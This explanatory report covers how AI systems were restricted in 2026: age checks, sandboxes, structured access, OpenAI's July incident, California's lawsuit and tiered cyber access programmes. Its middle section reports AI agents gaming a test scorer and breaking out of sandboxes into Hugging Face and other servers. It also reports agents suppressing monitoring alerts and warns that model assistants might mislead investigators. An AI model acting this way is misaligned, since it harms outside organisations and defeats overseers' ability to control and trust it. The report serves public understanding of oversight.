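# Sandboxes, Access Tiers and Use Bans for AI Systems: Who Is Restricted, Who Enforces and Who Pays

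## What it means to restrict where and how an AI system runs

A restriction on an AI system limits where the system may run, who may use it, or what anyone may do with it. Companies build such limits into their software and write them into their terms of service; governments impose them through statutes, export orders and contracts. Most recent disputes concern large general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code or carry out tasks. These models are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an explanation of how a virus adapts to new hosts can help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to start an epidemic. A limit strict enough to stop the would-be attacker usually hinders the laboratory too, and much of the argument over restrictions is about who should bear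 that burden.

### From the rule to the user: ChatGPT's age check

In January 2026 OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of software that estimates whether a user of its chatbot, ChatGPT, is under 18. Those under 18 get a more limited version, which has been called ChatGPT for Teens since its launch in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). It cuts back graphic violence, sexual and romantic roleplay, risky viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting.

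A prediction model applies the rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals the model uses, including how long an account has existed, the hours when its owner is active and the age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation and explains that a prediction can move an account into the teen version even if the user has entered an adult's date of birth.

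An adult whom the model misclassifies as a teenager gets an email and a prompt. The account keeps working with the teen limits on. To lift them, the adult verifies their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, paying subscribers were among the adults stuck in teen mode, and one Reddit user threatened to cancel rather than send a selfie.

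The model also mistakes minors for adults, at times about 12% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Some 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the model would treat about 12 million of them as adults. At a given level of accuracy, a stricter threshold catches more of these minors but also sends more adults to Persona. OpenAI chooses the threshold, and TechRadar reports that it leans towards caution in doubtful cases.

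### Three families of restriction

An age check limits access by sorting users and giving them different versions of a system. Companies and governments also sort users by identity, employer and country. An access tier is a level of permission that sets which model, or which of its abilities, a user may use.

Isolation limits the system instead of the user. A technical sandbox is a computing environment that restricts which files, networks and tools a program can reach. In a sandbox, an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, might be able to edit files in one folder but not open any websites.

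A use ban forbids a purpose or a user, regardless of what the system can do. Several US cities have barred their police from using face recognition, and OpenAI's rules for its 2020 model GPT-3 barred using it for spam.

The three kinds of restriction require different amounts of knowledge about the user. Isolation requires none, as long as the sandbox is secure. An access limit requires the company to know who the user is. A use ban requires it to know what the user intends to do, which is rarely clear from a request. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this problem with a researcher who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) reports that the researcher was using Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it, which clearly breached the access limit, but the researcher's purpose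 was unclear. Anthropic called the work "clearly dual use in nature" and banned the accounts in this and similar cases, but said it was not asserting any intent to harm.

Besides an isolated environment, "sandbox" can mean a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a firm tests a product under an agreed plan, sometimes with some rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, proposed one in November 2015 and opened it to applications in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how each firm got a case officer and could receive a waiver of particular rules, or a restricted authorisation that allowed only the business set out in the test plan. Of 146 applicants in the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had begun testing by October 2017.

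An engineer's sandbox keeps a program away from the outside world, whereas the FCA's sandbox released products to real customers. It protected those customers with conditions such as extra capital or a guarantee of refunds if a money transfer went missing.

### Staged release, structured access and open weights

The idea that a developer might hold back a language model became widely known in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it chose a staged release, in which a developer publishes a system in steps and studies the effects of each. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February,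 one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion, followed in November.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It is hard to tell whether that time prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse but hardly any attempts, though Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be harder to spot. Students at two universities independently rebuilt GPT-2. One decided against publishing, while another group released a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI eventually concluded that secrecy would not stop a motivated imitator.

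Another weakness of staged release is that a stage can end early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the model afterwards. The model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a different approach, in which the developer lets people use a model without giving them the means to copy or alter it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purposes, and which abilities they can use. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by changing the model or building their own. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which customers reached through OpenAI's servers. GPT-2 did not qualify because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at the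 risky things, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

Hosting matters because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request. The developer can check the account, screen the request, filter the answer, cap the number of queries and keep a record. It can also change the rules later or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it cut off all customers from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export order.

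An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. After release, the developer cannot see users' requests or recall the copies. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and share the altered version. Publishing only part of a system does little to help. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had a complete system.

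A developer can keep some control over a downloaded model by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or by training it so that any later change ruins its performance. Shevlane judged such methods much harder to make work than hosting. A statute or a licence can still forbid a use, but the developer cannot watch for violations on someone else's computer. Hosting, however, requires the developer to pay for servers and staff, which many university laboratories cannot afford.

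### Five questions about any restriction

A restriction on an AI system raises five questions: who writes the rule, who carries it out, whom it binds, who bears the cost, and who can see a decision and contest it. The answers are often different parties, and a complaint about a restriction may concern only one of them.

OpenAI writes the rule for the age check, applies it with a prediction model, and uses its contractor Persona to settle disputes. The check applies to ChatGPT users who have not yet verified their age, including adults, although its purpose is to protect teenagers. Adults misclassified as minors lose functions or have to give Persona a selfie, while minors misclassified as adults are at risk of harm. Users can see their age category in the settings, but not which signals produced it. They can contest the category through Persona or write to OpenAI to object to the use of their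 data, so either the company or its contractor handles the complaint.

The same questions apply to governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers for the most capable models, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

### Two forms of uneven enforcement

People who call a restriction unfair may mean that the enforcer treated like cases differently. For example, two companies might have models with the same flaw, but only one receives an order. RUSI sees this danger in how US authorities deal with AI developers. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and the pressure falls "unevenly, firm by firm". Unequal treatment is hard to prove because the enforcer can nearly always name some difference between the cases, and it is even harder to prove when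 the criteria are secret.

The other complaint is that a uniform rule burdens some people more than others. Age estimation from photographs is one example. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested six prototype programs for the US standards agency NIST on about eleven million pictures. Accuracy varied strongly with sex, region of birth, age and image quality. For people aged 18 to 24, one program missed the true age by an average of 3.0 years on photographs from immigration offices and 4.5 years on photographs from border crossings. So someone with a poor camera may have to show ID when someone with a good camera would not.

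None of the six programs came from Persona, so these figures describe the technology in general, not OpenAI's supplier. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that error rates and the gaps between groups were both falling in May 2026. Even so, one of the new programs wrongly failed 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, the lowest and second-lowest such rates NIST had recorded.

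A restriction can also affect people in some occupations more than others. A filter on questions about dangerous pathogens barely affects most users, but it can obstruct people whose job is to study them. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how Claude's limits reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. They needed an exemption or a narrower filter, since more consistent enforcement would not have helped them. Exemptions again raise the question of who decides which applicants deserve them.

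### Why restrict, and who watches the restrictor

One reason to restrict AI systems is to prevent misuse. Origo reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI expanded the chatbot's abilities in the summer of 2025, and that experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. Anthropic counted dozens of possibly malicious uses of its models between December 2025 and September 2026. Restrictions can also prevent accidents, since a program without access to a file cannot delete it by mistake. And they give defenders time, for example to repair a security flaw before a model that can find it becomes available to everyone.

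Restrictions seem more likely to delay determined people than to stop them, though a delay can still be very valuable if somebody uses it to prepare. Researchers at the technology company Cisco needed only five exchanges to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, according to Origo. Someone shut out of a hosted model can also turn to an open-weight one, and RUSI notes that the gap between the two has narrowed sharply, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of cyberattack.

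Shevlane acknowledged the main worry about restriction, which is that structured access gives power to developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not be accountable for their choices. He did not think open release would solve this. People who download a model can use it freely but have no say over how others use it, and some tools mainly strengthen those who are already powerful. Employees, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss. He instead proposed rules set by governments or independent bodies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had already suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

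According to RUSI, developers were still setting most access terms case by case in 2026. Governments had begun to assert a role in setting them, in very different ways. The EU's AI Act gives officials a published legal basis for demanding access to a model. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of new models before anyone else receives them, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

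## OpenAI's isolated test environments in 2026

When OpenAI tests an unreleased model on its own computers, it sets the restrictions, enforces them and owns the restricted system. This doesn't cut off any customers or keep applicants waiting for approval. The arrangement became a public matter in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of OpenAI's technical sandboxes and into another company's servers.

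### What an agent loses in a sandbox

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix an error in its billing program. A limit on files lets the agent open only the billing folder. The agent cannot delete payroll files by mistake, but it also cannot check whether the payroll software relies on the code it is changing. A limit on processes keeps the agent from seeing or interfering with other running programs, including other agents, so it cannot test its repair against the live database.

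Without a network connection, the agent cannot attack anyone's website, look up a manual or download a missing component. A sandbox can also exclude credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that prove an identity to a computer. An agent with internet access and no credentials can read public pages but cannot send email from the company's account or change shared code.

Each limit on an agent makes it less useful, so developers allow exceptions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. For some tasks, OpenAI switched off internet access but still let agents install software through an internal service.

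### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many were assigned problems that OpenAI's models had never solved, which made up 198 of the 898 in the test.

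The agents got past the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best count of those involved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI invited in. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

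Agents stuck on impossible tasks were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results. Some agents noted that the activity was unethical and did not take part. But the attack involved more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

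The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also moved private evaluation data into a public dataset. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, lost control of a test environment, and Fortune (2026) reports that the models hacked four unnamed services besides Hugging Face. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says they did not touch customer data.

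Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

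OpenAI already had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had also left out the instructions and filters it applies when customers use its models. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual set-up cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Evaluators have a good reason to test without such protections, because they need to know what a model can do at its most dangerous. But with no monitoring either, the sandbox was nearly the only barrier. When it failed, Hugging Face bore much of the cost, although it was OpenAI that had avoided the expense of monitoring.

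### An investigation by invitation

Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account of the attack, and the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the independent study. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

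OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the adequacy of the planned repairs. The later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster fell outside the chosen dates. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier estimated that a full investigation tracing the behaviour to its causes in training could take weeks or months.

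The records were so long that the team had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them. METR warned that these copies made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the team on purpose. The warning matters more for the account of why the agents acted than for the main figures. To check how complete its records were, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. It concluded that its records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

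METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that affects any investigator who depends on invitations. A harsh report might discourage other companies from requesting one, and this concern influenced some drafting decisions, although the team stood by its conclusions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted more than invited access, and his demand appears in the ITPro headline *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

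### Two pauses and an offline copy of the web

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that may have critical hacking abilities, also stayed on hold for longer, until researchers could move it into more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety research.

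OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. False alarms can therefore delay researchers, much as errors in ChatGPT's age check can prevent adults from using some functions.

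The company also removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. Agents instead browse what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they keep browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. It will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but has not said how good those safeguards must be.

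On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to escape its offline environment and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The breakout was small, but it is more worrying because it happened after OpenAI had tightened the isolation.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for further ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few outside connections OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that none of the routes to the internet was easy to exploit without its monitors noticing. OpenAI ran this test itself, with its own models, and fixed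 the weaknesses it found.

People who had worked at OpenAI said isolation was harder than some critics thought. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report, cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who said that thousands of researchers build and alter the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. The offline world isolates only the models, so research teams don't have to move.

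Adler's point about acting alone is still relevant. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories met comparable standards. But Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy, so OpenAI was not entirely alone.

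### A stop button and a paper trail

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job gets an identification number, and a model produces output for that job only while Control Room lists it as authorised. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, so a fault in the safety system can halt research.

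The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program orders the stop. In July the agents had been active for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI has not published an independent test of Control Room, or figures on how often it stops jobs and how many of those stops follow false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

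Any research job in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risks of the work. Aviation and nuclear power use the same method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries. The requirement gives researchers more paperwork to complete before they can start an experiment.

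A model must then pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work and another before the public can. Passing the first review lifts many of the sandbox's restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy, mentions broader access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases, and the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation whose models are under review.

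In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the project, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could work against their developer without the safeguards detecting it. These projects could reveal a good deal about the monitors, but none mainly tests whether the sandboxes contain the models. The US government's voluntary preview of new models before release probably wouldn't have covered the main model in the July attack either, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

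### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's two claims. California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the possible damage outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. No court has yet ruled on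 either claim.

The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and, as IBTimes UK points out, does not mean 80 confirmed attacks. By comparison, OpenAI launched its public framework for reporting misaligned behaviour with six reports, according to its research list, *Safety Systems*. Bonta's office had served an investigative subpoena in October, which, unlike METR's visit, did not depend on an invitation.

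California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, half the value of the computing credits METR used in six days. A different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is asking for an order that would force the company to run monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

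OpenAI already does much of this voluntarily. It plans to write the new safeguards into its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy it can revise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A court order could keep OpenAI from loosening these rules when a competitor pulls ahead, which is probably the most useful thing the suit could achieve.

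Such an order would be hard to enforce. A regulator can set a technical standard in advance and send inspectors, but a judge would have to decide what makes a sandbox secure and then rely on experts to check it. The September breakout shows how quickly a standard that looks adequate can fail. The deception claim also depends on what a company has said, so a developer that promised nothing about its sandboxes would be harder to sue for deception.

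The suit may also make companies less candid. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers might decide to publish less. Bonta would answer that voluntary disclosure was already failing. In the complaint, he blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for the fact that nobody knows the full extent of the problem.

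OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, for example, has disclosed unapproved actions by its models on other organisations' systems. The scale of the July attack gives California a reason to start with OpenAI, but a victory would leave all other developers free to set their own sandbox rules.

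## Identity checks and access tiers for models that can find security flaws

A developer that sells access to a model has to decide which customers to trust, in addition to controlling the model as it did in the test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that decision in 2026, when their models became good enough at finding security flaws to help attackers as well as the people who fix software.

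### Project Glasswing's first 200 members

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead it gave access, through Project Glasswing, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 of them, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered the members up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

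Within weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model could often also write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to attack a system, without human guidance. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted its partners to repair their software first. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

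On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sensible way to ration something scarce, but it left nearly everyone else waiting. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of them. Organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

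### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked some requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to Glasswing members as an upgrade. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. A US export order interrupted access to both models later that month, but Anthropic has kept the pairing for their successors.

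In April, Anthropic's vetting determined who could use the company's strongest model at all. Because of the pairing, since June it has determined only who can use that model with fewer blocks. Many people lose little by going without approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test of scientific research tasks on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity, Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores, so how much a security tester loses without approval is unknown. The loss is probably much larger, since Anthropic told Axios in June that Fable would turn away some legitimate security work.

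### Three tiers for security professionals

People whose security work Claude blocks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program had one access level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models until 6 October, when Anthropic introduced three tiers and added Mythos. Every tier includes the same models, but higher tiers allow riskier kinds of work.

Defense Access covers responding to incidents, analyzing malicious software and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access covers writing exploits and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. The conditions in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December 2026.

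| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | The same, plus proof of security credentials that varies with the type of applicant | Business check; authority to test critical systems; list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
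| Users | No default limit for organisations; individual access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days; stricter rules from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login; keys replaced every seven days; company accounts and devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
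| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |
| US government | No stated role | No stated role | Works with Anthropic on the review of every application |

Applicants attest that they have the security controls, and Anthropic's software enforces some of them. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. The instructions on access keys are inconsistent. Red Team applicants must attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but the set-up guide tells them to turn keys off.

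Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. The default period for Mythos models is 30 days. This is a burden for security staff, whose requests may describe unfixed flaws. Organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it, and Anthropic is preparing an option to store the data in a customer's own cloud.

Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. For each service, a firm that works for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

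Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That condition is only a slight limit, because Anthropic also decides whether a violation has occurred.

In an earlier October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic explained more about why it might refuse an applicant. It said it considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current version omits these factors, so a rejected applicant is less likely to work out why. The earlier version also let Glasswing members, which Anthropic had picked by hand, move into Specialized Access without fresh approval for current models, so they did not have to compete with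 new applicants.

### What happened to the appeal form

In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledged that the company would occasionally reject eligible applicants to the programme by mistake, and offered them a form for reporting the error or appealing. The current rules have no such form and advise rejected applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

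Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* still offers a help form to people who have used up their attempts at the identity check, and an appeal form to people whose accounts Anthropic has banned. Neither form is meant for a firm that passes the identity check but whose evidence Anthropic finds too weak, or for a firm that loses its tier but keeps its account. Such a firm could ask Anthropic to reconsider, but it has no published right to a review.

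Reapplying works well for someone who forgot to attach a certificate. If the evidence was complete and the reviewer misread it, the applicant has nothing to add and can only hope for a different reading. Even if the review met its target time, a second decision on Red Team Access would come three weeks after the first.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak

OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme in February with identity checks for individuals, an invitation-only route to more permissive models and $10 million in credits. In April, a week after Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners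 and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a user who asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers a program that detects vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but will not run it against a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for a live attack and breaks into a test service.

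In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work and allows more advanced testing.

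Individuals can apply only for Blue, much as they can get only Defense Access from Anthropic. To get Blue, they must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Since 1 October they have also needed a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Organisations can apply for Blue or Red, but they need separate approval on top of Red to use the most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

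The two companies' positions have partly reversed since April. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for anyone who has only Blue, so an independent researcher cannot get reduced refusals on them. At Anthropic, the same researcher can apply for Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest model for security work, although offensive work is still prohibited.

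OpenAI also publishes less about how it decides who gets access. It asks organisations about their security capabilities and planned work. Anthropic lists the certificates and accreditations it accepts, but OpenAI's Daybreak help pages do not. They also set no limit on users or target waiting time, and don't mention any US government review of applicants. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria", but one factor in the decision is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to measure.

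OpenAI is less prescriptive about data. Daybreak approval does not change a customer's retention settings, and customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data must arrange that separately. Those that do can still use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up additional safety processing.

OpenAI gives rejected applicants even less information than Anthropic does. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, though some applicants get another attempt. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised for the error, but these users had to reapply under the current requirements.

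### Three applicants

Suppose a bank's red team, a two-person testing firm and a volunteer who maintains an open-source program all apply to use these models to test software.

The bank's red team consists of employees who attack the bank's own systems to find weaknesses. Under Anthropic's rules, the team can apply for Red Team Access if the bank has an Enterprise or API plan. The team must prove that the bank has a security programme, for which the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report is enough. It must also give its name, lead and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It needs one sign of competence, such as certified staff or a redacted report from an earlier test. If the bank counts as a critical infrastructure operator, it must also provide its listing in a sector registry.

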